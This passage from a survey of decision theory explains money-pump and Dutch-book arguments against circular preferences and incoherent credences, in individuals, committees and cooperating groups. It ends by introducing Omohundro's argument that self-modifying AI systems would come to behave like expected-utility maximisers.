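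Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a general version within Savage's theory. If the group respects unanimity in a weak sense, one member is a dictator. If it respects unanimity in a stronger sense, no solution exists. Both results need a technical assumption, roughly that no member's probabilities or utilities are a combination of the other members', and without it there can be exceptions. An earlier version of the paper, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), adds that the outright impossibility disappears if the members agree about either facts or values, meaning that they all have the same probabilities or all have the same utilities. If they have the same probabilities, the group can sum their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they have the same utilities, the group can average their probabilities. Its expected utility for any option is then the average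 of theirs, so it never goes against a unanimous preference.

Mongin later called these results "quasi-Arrovian", but he did not conclude that groups need dictators. According to Qu, he argued that the agreement to fight is spurious, since Dana and Emil can't both be right about who will win. They agree to duel only because they disagree about both who will win and who they want to win. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish two ways for a group to respond. Under an ex ante criterion, the group follows what its members unanimously want before they know how things will turn out. Under an ex post criterion, it follows their unanimous preferences about the final results and applies its own decision theory to the uncertainty. A group can satisfy both criteria if its members agree on the probabilities, but otherwise it generally has to choose. Under the ex ante criterion, the group lets Dana and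 Emil fight because both want to, but under the ex post criterion, with equal weights, it stops them because the loser would lose more than the winner gains, whoever wins.

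## Agents that look ahead: the money pump attacked and rebuilt (1983–2022)

The three-swap pump works on people and committees that decide on each offer without considering later ones. An agent that knows the whole series in advance can do better by using what game theorists call backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last offer, uses that answer to decide about the offer before it, and continues back to the present offer.

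Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and holds A. It knows that a seller will offer it C, then B, then A again, at $1 per swap, and will leave at the first refusal. At the third offer, the agent would hold B and would pay to get A back, bringing its total spending to $3. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A for $3, and the agent would rather keep C, having spent $1. So the first offer is a choice between keeping A for nothing and getting C for $1. The agent prefers C even at that price, so it accepts, then refuses B, and the seller leaves. The agent has paid once, for something it prefers to what it had, so it has not suffered a sure loss.

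But to escape the pump, an agent has to foresee its own choices as well as the seller's offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent that surveys all the plans open to it, rules out paying to get A back because keeping A is plainly better, and settles on getting B. It makes the first two swaps as planned. By the third offer it can no longer keep A for free, so it has to choose between keeping B and paying to get A back, and it prefers to pay.

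According to Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), the philosopher Frederic Schick raised the objection from foresight in 1986. An agent who sees that several trades together lose money can refuse them as a set, even if each looks good on its own. If that is right, the basic pump works only on agents that consider each trade separately, and it gives other agents no reason to change their preferences.

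### A seller who doesn't give up

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, replied with a pump that works even on agents who look ahead. It has exactly three rounds and needs a persistent seller, who repeats any refused offer in the next round. For simplicity, only the swap from B back to A costs money. A− is A less that payment, and the agent prefers A to A− and A− to B.

Suppose the agent refuses C in the first round. If it refused again in the second, it would accept C in the third, because it prefers C to A. If it accepted C in the second round, it would get B in the third. It prefers B to C, so it would accept C in the second round, and refusing at the start therefore leads to B.

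Now suppose the agent accepts C in the first round. The seller then offers B. If the agent accepts B, it will pay to return to A in the last round and end up with A−. If it refuses, the seller will offer B again and the agent will take it. The agent prefers A− to B, so it will accept B the first time. In the first round, then, accepting C leads to A− and refusing it leads to B. The agent therefore makes all three swaps and pays to get back A, which it could have kept for free.

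The weak point of this argument is backward induction, which requires the agent to assume that it would act rationally after any move, even an irrational one. But an agent that has just made a mistake has some reason to distrust itself. Suppose it expects that, after accepting C in the first round, it would irrationally keep C and refuse B twice. Accepting would then lead to C and refusing would lead to B, so it should refuse. Accepting is therefore a mistake, and the agent expects to behave irrationally only after making it. The agent can have these expectations, be perfectly rational now, and pay nothing.

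### Paying at the outset

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz built their own pump to avoid this problem. The agent again holds A, and the seller has three offers:

- Offer 1: pay a small fee and keep A, and the seller leaves. If the agent refuses, it gets offer 2.
- Offer 2: swap A for B, and the seller leaves. If the agent refuses, it gets offer 3.
- Offer 3: swap A for C. If the agent refuses, it keeps A. Either way the seller leaves.

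At offer 3 the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between B now and C later, and it would take B. At offer 1 it is choosing between A− now and B later. It prefers A−, so it pays the fee, in effect paying the seller not to make two offers that it was free to refuse.

Here the agent doesn't have to trust itself after a mistake, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Suppose that refusing offer 1 were rational. The agent would then still trust itself at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, it would still trust itself at offer 3 and take C. But then refusing offer 2 would mean getting C instead of B, which isn't rational, so the agent would take B at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would therefore mean getting B instead of A−, which isn't rational either, so the agent has to accept offer 1 and pay.

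The same design works for a cycle of any length. It can also cost the agent any amount, provided that one more cent never changes which of two neighbouring options it prefers. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's example, the seller first asks for $1,000,000.02 to let the agent keep A. If the agent refuses, the seller offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. The agent prefers each offer to the next, so it accepts the first and pays over a million dollars. To do this, it would have to reason back through about 100 million offers, and its preference for B over C would have to be the same whether it was rich or poor. The version with three offers doesn't need these very strong assumptions.

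To get from this pump to the conclusion that circular preferences are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* uses six premises:

- The agent reasons by backward induction, at least at points that it can reach without making an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay some small amount to get it.
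- What it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter how unlikely the agent is to meet such a seller. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm. The most disputed premise is separability, which makes the agent's past choices irrelevant.

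### Keeping to a plan

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. It can plan to refuse every offer in the upfront pump. Following that plan, it turns down C at offer 3, even though it prefers C to A, and ends up with A and all its money.

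A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, makes a similar complaint. An agent with a memory could, for example, refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. At offer 3 it would remember turning down B, so it would refuse C. At offer 2 it would remember turning down A−, so it would refuse B. It too would keep A for free. Gustafsson doesn't deny that agents remember, but he thinks the memory gives them no reason to keep A when they now prefer C.

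In 1989 the economist Mark Machina adapted Diamond's argument for the coin toss into an appealing example of letting the past count. A mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and then has no wish to toss again. She seems to take account of a part of the decision tree that she can no longer reach. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies, as the hospital with one kidney could, that a treat won fairly is a different outcome from one simply handed over. If the outcomes are described that way, the mother is only looking ahead.

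An agent with circular preferences could try the same move and say that "A for a fee, when I could have had A for free" is a different outcome from "A for a fee". It might rank the first below B and the second above it. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is rational to care about fairness but not about a missed bargain, because that is a sunk cost. He also thinks it is not rational to care about a plan merely because one once adopted it. He admits that these judgements about what is worth caring about go beyond a purely formal decision theory. Anyone who thinks that keeping to one's plans matters in itself will not accept his answer.

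He has other answers to other forms of resoluteness. If the agent follows its plan against its own preference at the time, it acts irrationally, since that preference already covers everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, the money-pump argument has succeeded, because the original preferences had to go. And if the agent makes itself unable to deviate, like Odysseus tied to the mast, it has used an option that wasn't among the seller's three offers. We can add that option to the tree, but we can also attach a cost to it that is high enough to make paying the seller look better. (A milder kind of resoluteness only asks the agent to keep to its plan when it has no preference for deviating. That doesn't help here, because the agent strictly prefers to deviate, but it does matter for incomplete preferences.)

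The most important answer is the one about acting against one's preference, and the philosopher Johanna Thoma found a tension behind it in 2020. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should do as well as it can by its preferences among the options still open. Blaming the agent for its final loss makes sense if it should do well by its preferences among the options open at the start. An agent that violates the axioms can't always meet both standards. Gustafsson replies that a money-pump argument is meant to show this, since an agent that satisfies the axioms never has to choose between the two standards. That is a good reply to someone who accepts both. But someone who accepts only the first can say that the agent chose correctly at every offer and so did nothing wrong, and a resolute agent can reject the first and accept only the second.

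Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he doesn't think rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks its demands apply to single actions rather than whole courses of action. Although he invented the first money pump that works on agents with foresight, he also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. Whether resoluteness is rational matters less for predicting what agents will do than whether they can be resolute, since those that can will keep their cyclic preferences without losing money.

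The philosopher Arif Ahmed defended another way to escape the money pump in 2017. An agent could follow a rule of avoiding, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. Nobody would pick A− from a list that includes A, so an agent with this rule refuses offer 1. It then takes B and pays nothing.

Gustafsson thinks that the proof by contradiction above still applies to this agent. He also has a pump for it that uses a lottery. The agent holds a ticket that will bring it A, B or C, each with a chance of one in three. The seller offers to leave for $1. If the agent refuses, the seller waits for the draw and then offers, for $2, to swap A for C, B for A or C for B. The agent would accept any of these swaps, so refusing at the start gives it the same chances of A, B and C but costs $2 instead of $1. It therefore pays the $1. Ahmed's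 rule can't prevent this, because paying $1 now and paying $2 later are both worse than keeping the ticket and paying nothing.

### From cycles to transitivity

All these pumps work against cycles of strict preference. A diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta, but is indifferent between soup and pasta, violates transitivity without such a cycle. At offer 3, this diner would have no particular reason to swap soup for pasta, so the argument would stop there.

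*Money-Pump Arguments* gives two ways to turn this pattern into a cycle. The first is to add a charge to the soup, small enough that the diner still prefers it to salad. Since the diner was indifferent between pasta and soup without the charge, they should now prefer pasta to the charged soup. They also prefer salad to pasta, so the cycle is complete and the seller can start the pump. This assumes that any charge, however small, breaks indifference, which Gustafsson concedes is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves like an inability to compare, which a different pump handles.

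The other way is to offer the diner vouchers whose value depends on which of three chefs is on duty.

| Voucher | Chef 1 | Chef 2 | Chef 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | soup | salad | pasta |
| Second | salad | pasta | soup |
| Third | pasta | soup | salad |

The first voucher is better than the second if chef 1 or chef 2 is cooking, and just as good if chef 3 is. If the diner prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, they prefer the first voucher to the second. By the same reasoning, they prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, which is a strict cycle. This argument relies on the principle about gambles instead of the assumption about small charges.

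Neither approach applies to a diner who cannot compare soup and pasta at all. The case for full transitivity therefore also depends on the case for completeness, but the case against cycles does not.

### When the agent is a committee

Ana (A ≻ B ≻ C), Ben (B ≻ C ≻ A) and Cleo (C ≻ A ≻ B) have a majority cycle. In the earlier example, they kept the committee from losing money in the basic pump by thinking ahead. That defence fails against the upfront pump. Suppose that the committee holds A, that the members split the seller's $3 fee equally, and that everyone knows everyone else's ranking. The table starts with the last offer because the members reason backwards from it.

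| Offer | What the vote decides | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A for C | C or A | Ben, Cleo | Ana |
| 2: A for B | B now or C later | Ana, Ben | Cleo |
| 1: pay $3 and keep A | A for $1 each now or B later | Ana, Cleo | Ben |

The committee pays because its members look ahead, although all three would rather have kept A for free. Gustafsson notes that a book on voting theory by Hervé Moulin contains a similar construction from 1983, long before philosophers had the upfront pump.

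In the lottery pump, the committee holds a ticket for A, B or C, and whichever it draws, a majority will vote to swap it for another. Before the draw, each member faces the same chances of A, B and C whether the committee pays the seller now or swaps later. Swapping later costs more, so every member votes to pay now.

A unanimity committee escapes both pumps. Somebody always vetoes the later swaps, so there is no reason to pay the seller to leave.

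The upfront pump also depends on the members predicting one another correctly, which a single agent doesn't have to do. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that Ben would vote to keep A at offer 3. She then expects the committee to keep A for free, so she votes against paying. Ben also votes against it. At offer 2, Ana and Cleo vote down B. Ben and Cleo then vote for C, which Ana likes least, but the committee keeps the $3 it would have paid if she had predicted Ben's vote correctly.

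In 2014 Tom Dougherty designed a pump that needs no such predictions. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe it, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The seller offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, then a unit of C for one of B, then a unit of B for one of A at a small charge. If the value of a unit doesn't depend on how many the agent has, each swap is an improvement whether or not the others happen. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find these conditions too restrictive for a general argument, but a committee could easily meet them. Two of its three members would gain from each swap and vote for it, however they expected the other votes to go. After three votes the committee would hold the same units it started with and would have paid the charge.

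Does the committee's loss show that something is wrong with it? The philosopher Brian Hedden defends individuals against money-pump arguments by comparing them to groups. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached together, yet neither player is thought irrational. Hedden suggests treating a person at different times in the same way. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that the players face a dilemma only because they want different things, whereas a person in a money pump has the same preferences at every offer and so should be able to coordinate with themselves.

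That answer may be right about individuals, but it doesn't apply to committees. A different pair decides at each offer, and each pair gets what it wants from its own choice. Nobody in the committee has the circular preferences that the argument is directed against, and no pair can carry out a plan to refuse all three offers. The committee loses money in the same way that the two players in the dilemma lose out.

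Separability also means something different for a committee. For a single agent, it is the premise that having made a plan gives the agent no reason to keep to it. Whether it holds for a committee depends on whether one majority's decision binds the next. All three members would rather have A for free than pay $1 each for it, so before the first offer they would all sign an agreement to refuse every offer. If a simple majority can cancel the agreement, Ben and Cleo will cancel it at offer 3 to get C. All three can foresee this, so the agreement doesn't stop the committee from paying. If cancelling takes a unanimous vote, Ana will refuse to cancel at offer 3 and Cleo will refuse at offer 2, so the committee keeps A and its money.

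Gustafsson objected that self-binding adds an option to the decision tree, and that a high enough cost would make that option unattractive. Suppose a seller would charge each member of a committee $1. The members should sign an enforceable agreement that costs them 50 cents each, but if the agreement costs $2 each, they should pay the seller instead. Many groups don't face this choice because they already have rules against reopening decisions.

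## Sure losses spread over several people (from 1990)

Ana, Ben and Cleo lost money because they wanted different things. People who want the same thing can also lose money together if they disagree about the facts. The philosopher David Christensen described such a case in 1991. He thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, and his wife thinks there is a 50% chance. A bookmaker offers him a bet that wins him $1 if it stays dry and costs him $3 if it rains. The bookmaker then separately offers his wife a bet that wins her $2 if it rains and costs her $2 if it stays dry. If both accept, the couple loses $1 whether or not it rains.

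Each bet is fair to the person who takes it. He expects 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0, and she expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $2 = $0, so they both accept.

| Weather | Christensen | His wife | The couple together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| Dry | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

In effect, the bookmaker has paid Christensen $1 for a ticket that pays $4 if it rains, and sold the same ticket to Christensen's wife for $2. *Should we agree?* (2022) gives the general result, which it credits to Ryder (1981) and Gillies (1991). Whenever two members of a group have different credences, or degrees of confidence, in the same claim, there are two bets, one acceptable to each member, that together are certain to lose the group money.

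### One person at two times

Christensen used the example of a couple to attack a Dutch book argument about how one person's credences should change over time. Most Bayesians think they should change by conditionalisation, which means that when you learn something, your new credence in a claim should equal your earlier credence in that claim on the supposition that you would learn what you did.

Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* illustrates the argument with a Mars rover. Suppose you are 40% confident that it will launch and 30% confident that it will land, which it can do only if it launches. If you learn that it has launched, conditionalisation requires you to be 30/40 = 75% confident that it will land, but suppose you would be only 50% confident. Before the launch, you accept a bet that wins you $25 if the rover lands and costs you $75 if it launches but fails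 to land. After the launch, you accept a bet that wins you $50 if it fails to land and costs you $50 if it lands. If the rover launches, you therefore lose $25 whether or not it lands. A bookmaker can make you lose even if it never launches by adding a side bet that wins you $6 if it launches and costs you $4 if it doesn't. You then lose $19 if it launches and $4 if it doesn't.

Christensen pointed out that this argument has the same form as the one about the couple. In both cases there are two sets of credences, each coherent by itself, and a bookmaker who trades between them. But nobody thinks that he has to agree with his wife about the weather. If their joint loss doesn't show that either of them is irrational, the rover bets don't show that you were irrational to change your mind as you did. The argument proves too much. (Christensen left Dutch books about credences at a single time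 alone, since there one set of credences accepts all the bets.)

Donald Gillies drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He extended the Dutch book argument to social groups and held that a group with a common interest should agree on its betting rates. Darrell Rowbottom later sided with Gillies, asking whether it could be rational for a couple with joint funds, who can easily talk to each other, to keep placing bets that guarantee them a loss.

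*Group level interpretations of probability* defends an account in which a group's degrees of belief are the betting rates its members have agreed on, rather than beliefs they all hold. Christensen could stay at 25% for rain and his wife at 50%, as long as both used, say, 40% whenever they bet with joint money. The bookmaker would then have nothing to gain by going from one to the other. This somewhat weakens Christensen's objection, because the group has a reason to coordinate its bets even if its members have no reason to change their minds. But Easwaran and Stern doubt that betting rates and beliefs can be separated so easily. A couple who don't know which offers each of them will face have to agree in advance on how much they would risk on rain for how much gain, and that ratio functions as a credence.

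### Three hats and one purse

In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) explain how they tried to build a Dutch book against a group. Unlike the couple, who disagreed from the start, the group's members begin with the same credences, want the same thing and know each other to be rational.

Alice, Barbara and Carol each put on a hat in the dark. A separate toss of a fair coin has decided whether each hat is black or white. The three share a purse, each wants only to increase the money in it, and each can bet from it without asking the others. Six of the eight possible combinations include both colours, so all three are 75% confident that the hats don't all match. Any of them would therefore pay a bookmaker $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the hats include both colours.

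Then the lights go on, and each player can see the other two hats but not her own. At least one player always sees two hats of the same colour. The hats all match only if hers is that colour too, so she is now 50% confident that they don't all match. The bookmaker offers to buy one such ticket from the group for $2. If she sells it, the group has bought at $3 and sold at $2, so it loses $1 whatever colour the hats are. The group seems to have lost even though all three players updated their credences correctly.

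But the player who sees two matching hats has a reason not to sell. Suppose Alice is that player, and Barbara and Carol will offer to sell if they also see matching hats. The table shows what the group gains from the bookmaker's second offer.

| Alice's choice | All three hats match (50%) | Alice's hat is different (50%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | +$2 | −$2 | $0 |
| Hold back | +$2 | $0 | $1 |

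If all the hats match, Barbara and Carol are in the same position as Alice, so one of them will sell the ticket even if Alice doesn't. If Alice's hat is different, the other two can see both colours and know that the ticket will pay out, so only Alice would sell it. Her offer therefore changes the outcome only when her hat is different, and in that case it does harm.

Barbara and Carol can work this out too. If all three hold back, the group's expected gain from the second offer is zero, and none of them can improve on that by stepping forward alone. *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2010) shows that this is the only equilibrium in which all three follow the same rule and never sell when they can see both colours. Their later article finds other equilibria, such as one in which only Alice ever sells. The bookmaker can't count on a sale in any of these that would survive an occasional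 slip by the players, so there is no sure loss.

Alice is still 50% confident that the hats don't all match, but she shouldn't bet at that rate. Suppose that all three offered to sell whenever they saw matching hats, and that the bookmaker picked one seller at random. If Alice's hat were different, he would be certain to pick her. If all the hats matched, he would pick her one time in three. The probability that the ticket will pay out, given that she is the one who sells it, is

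(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4

so she would be selling a ticket worth $3 for $2. A Dutch book against a group therefore needs an extra assumption, that members bet at their own credences without considering what the others will do. For Christensen and his wife the assumption is harmless. Only one of them is willing to take each bet, so neither has to wonder who else might take it, and Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the Dutch book against the couple works.

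They also caution that a Dutch book doesn't show which credences a group should have instead. Suppose someone claims that we should be 90% confident that it will either rain or not rain. A person who is 95% confident breaks this rule and can be exploited, but that isn't evidence for the rule. Similarly, the couple's loss doesn't show whether he or she is wrong about the weather.

If the bookmaker raises his second offer from $2 to $2.67, holding back is no longer the best rule, and the group's result depends on how its members decide.

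| How the members decide | Who offers to sell on seeing two matching hats | Expected gain from the second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the others | Anyone | −$0.33 |
| Each reasons about the others but can't talk to them | Anyone, with a probability of 29% | +$0.14 |
| They agree on a rule beforehand | One named member | +$0.33 |

Alice is indifferent between offering to sell and holding back when Barbara and Carol each offer with a probability of about 29%. If Alice offers, the group's expected gain is $0.67. If she holds back, the group gains $2.67 when all the hats match and Barbara or Carol sells. The expected gains are equal when the chance that at least one of the other two offers is 1/2, so each must offer with a probability of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

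Only members who ignore each other suffer a sure loss. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare members who make an agreement to a resolute agent. They compare members who can only predict one another to an agent who predicts its own later choices and adjusts its present ones to them. They admit that the second comparison is imperfect. Such an agent can use backward induction, but Alice has to predict players who are predicting her.

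Something similar happens when people with a common aim vote. In one of Bovens and Rabinowicz's examples, the members of an expedition vote on whether there are okapis in a forest, and a majority of yes votes releases the money for a study. Okapis are hard to spot but easy to recognise. A single vote matters only if the others are evenly divided, and in that case half of them have seen an okapi, so even a member who saw nothing should vote yes. But if everyone reasons like this, they will all vote yes even in a forest without okapis. One solution is to let members report honestly and require fewer yes votes.

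### When a loss counts against a group

Easwaran and Stern think Christensen and Rowbottom are each right about some cases. On their account, a collection is under rational pressure to be coherent, to the degree that it shares a value and can coordinate its actions to pursue it. The collection can be several people or one person at several times.

Suppose the couple are shopping for a dinner they will eat together. She expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic. He expects rain and buys a roast. Something has gone wrong, because they could have talked and perhaps settled on pasta, which suits any weather. The same disagreement doesn't matter in the car park beforehand. A bookmaker might be waiting there to exploit it, but Easwaran and Stern don't think couples normally have to plan for that. Gustafsson disagrees, holding that the possibility of an exploiter is enough to make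 the disagreement matter.

They test the condition on two politicians, Paul and Mitch, who belong to the same party but sit in different houses of Congress. Paul thinks the stock market has a 2/3 chance of rising in March, and Mitch thinks it has a 1/3 chance. Paul does something that will gain the party 1 point in the polls if the market rises and lose it 2 points if the market falls. Mitch does something that will gain the party 1 point if the market falls and lose it 2 points if the market rises. Each expects his own action to make no difference to the polls on average, but together they lose the party 1 point whether the market rises or falls.

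| Pair | Shared aim? | Able to coordinate? | Does a joint loss count against them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Mitch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul and Nancy, from the opposing party | No | No reason to | No |
| Paul and Sheldon, a donor whom the law bars from planning with him | Yes | No | No |

A group can also suffer a sure loss of accuracy, rather than of money or votes. Edward and Othniel are rival palaeontologists who disagree about which end of a fossil the head belongs on. Each is 80% confident in his own answer. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, one of them has an error of 0.04 and the other 0.64, for a total of 0.68. If both were 50% confident, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Colleagues who cared about their joint accuracy would have a reason to compromise, but rivals don't. Even for colleagues, Easwaran and Stern don't know how to weigh the arguments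 for coherence against those that philosophers of science have made for diversity of opinion within research groups.

Some groups share a value but can't share information. Easwaran and Stern imagine two mathematicians in 1965, Julia in Berkeley and Yuri in Leningrad, who each hold half of the solution to a famous problem. If the Cold War prevents the two from writing to each other, Easwaran and Stern call this a tragedy, not a failure of rationality. Members who can communicate a little should be as coherent as they can. One way to measure their coherence is by the loss a bookmaker could guarantee. If Christensen and his wife had time for only a few words and moved to 35% and 40%, the bookmaker's sure profit on the $4 ticket would fall from $1 to 20 cents.

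It isn't always clear what a group could have done, though. Someone who drank too much last night may be unable to remember what they learned then. We can excuse them because they can't recover the information, or blame them because they could have stayed sober. Easwaran and Stern allow both readings, but add that groups often ought to arrange for communication in advance, for example by making it somebody's job, so a group can't always excuse itself by saying that its members never spoke.

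People also belong to several groups at once. Angela, for example, is a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of a political party. If her colleagues in the lab, the church and the party disagree, she can't match all of them and also keep her own credences consistent from one day to the next. Easwaran and Stern offer no rule for which should give way.

Although they write about credences, their reasons also apply to the committee in the money pump. Ana, Ben and Cleo rank the options differently, but they all want to avoid paying the seller. If they can sign a binding agreement and don't, their loss counts against them. That gives them a reason to sign, but not a reason for Ana to adopt Ben's ranking. A group with a single goal and good communication, such as copies of one AI system that exchange messages, would be under much more pressure to act as one agent.

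### Avoiding losses without a common ranking

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, worked out what follows if the players in a game avoid sure losses as a group while each pursues their own aims. They imagine an outside observer who bets with all the players. A player who chooses one move over another shows that they prefer its payoffs. They should therefore accept a bet that applies only if they make that move, and that gives them its payoff in exchange for what the other move would have paid. The observer sets the size of each bet. An outcome of the game is jointly coherent if she cannot combine such bets so that she wins money at that outcome and loses money at none.

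In one of their games, Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Row always earns 1 less by playing bottom than by playing top. Right is better for Column only if Row plays bottom, so Column would choose right only in the hope that Row makes that mistake. The observer bets with both players and doubles her bet with Row.

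| Outcome | Observer wins from Row | Observer wins from Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom, left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, right | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Her bet with Column is risky by itself, but her winnings from Row more than cover the risk. The players lose as a group unless they play top and left, the only jointly coherent outcome.

Nau and McCardle's main theorem connects joint coherence to correlated equilibrium, an idea of the game theorist Robert Aumann. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of moves from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights work like this, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to see red. In symbols, for every player,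 every move j that the mediator might recommend and every other move k,

Σ π(j, s) × [u(j, s) − u(k, s)] ≥ 0

where s runs over the possible moves of the other players, π is the probability of a combination, and u is the player's payoff. The more familiar Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are statistically independent.

By the theorem, an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The proof uses a standard fact about linear inequalities to show that, for any outcome, there is either a combination of bets that wins at that outcome and never loses, or a correlated equilibrium in which the outcome can occur, but never both. Nau and McCardle also prove that every finite game has at least one jointly coherent outcome, so the players always have a way to avoid losing to the observer.

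They can do so even if they disagree about which outcomes are best, as another of Nau and McCardle's games shows.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 6, 6 |
| B | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |
| C | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| D | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is D and d, which pays each player 7. A mediator can instead pick one of the six combinations that pay 10 to one player and 5 to the other, each with probability 1/6. If Row hears "A", Column has heard "b" or "c" with equal probability. A is then worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 to Row, against 5 for B, 2.5 for C and 6 for D, so Row follows the recommendation. The same holds for the other recommendations and for Column. Each player expects 7.5, and the observer can't profit from them. Yet Row prefers Ab to Ac and Column prefers Ac to Ab, and the arrangement doesn't determine which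 of the two the group prefers.

Jointly coherent players act as if they all accepted one probability distribution over how the game will go. Nau and McCardle derive this common distribution from the absence of sure losses, whereas Aumann had assumed it. They also don't assume complete preferences, but they do assume that everyone's payoffs are known and that extra money is worth the same to a player however much they already have.

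Joint coherence doesn't ensure that a group does well. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always pays a player $1 more than cooperating, so the observer can win $1 from anyone who cooperates, at no risk to herself. Mutual cooperation is therefore jointly incoherent, although both players prefer it to mutual defection, which is coherent. This result assumes that choosing a move reveals a preference for its payoffs. Players who cooperate because they have signed a contract reveal no such preference and have no reason to take the observer's bets.

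### Groups that have to give reasons

Some groups need consistent opinions even if no bookmaker or observer is around. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it.

| | Did a contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
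| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the law. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma, and in 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general result about it, similar to Arrow's theorem. No procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any combination of individually consistent opinions, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

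A group like this can also lose money. Suppose that three directors of a company hold the judges' opinions, each with at least 95% confidence, and vote on bets with the company's funds. A majority will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if a contract forbade the act. A different majority will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the defendant did it. A third majority will sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if both are true. The company has then spent a net $110. If both are true, it receives $200 and pays out $100, so it loses $10. If only one is true, it receives $100 and again loses $10. If neither is true, it loses the whole $110. The directors share an aim and sit in the same room, so they meet Easwaran and Stern's condition. All three would reject the bets if they voted on them as a package.

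The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third. It will then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Or it can vote only on liability, but then it can't give reasons for its verdict, and later courts will have nothing to follow. A court that wants to be consistent and give reasons must sometimes hold an opinion that most of its members reject.

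The court example is also relevant to a dispute about why anyone should be consistent. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has argued that rationality imposes no requirements of its own. On his view, consistency only looks like a separate requirement because people who believe what they have reason to believe will be consistent anyway. Buchak and Pettit, in *Reasons and Rationality*, argue that judgement aggregation makes this view hard to apply to groups. The court example suggests a reason, since a majority of careful judges can support each of the court's answers and those answers can still contradict each other. The court therefore has to check separately that its answers are consistent.

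*Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* responds to the impossibility results by arguing that a group's opinions should depend on the group's reasons, which in matters of fact means its evidence, and not on its members' opinions at all. On this view, the court should ask what the evidence before it supports, not how many judges accept each claim. That would remove the conflict in principle, but the judges still have to decide what the evidence supports. If they disagree and vote on one question at a time, they can reach the same contradiction.

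## The coherence argument for AI and its first critics (2007–2024)

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought coherence arguments into the study of artificial intelligence with two papers, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Philosophers had asked whether an exploitable agent is irrational, whereas Omohundro asked what such an agent would do if it could rewrite its own program. The philosopher Adam Bales summarises this early reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). An AI system consists of code, so it can change itself more easily than a person can. A capable system will usually have an incentive to remove preferences that others can exploit, so we should expect it to remove them. If only expected-utility maximisers are safe from exploitation, the system will end up behaving like one.

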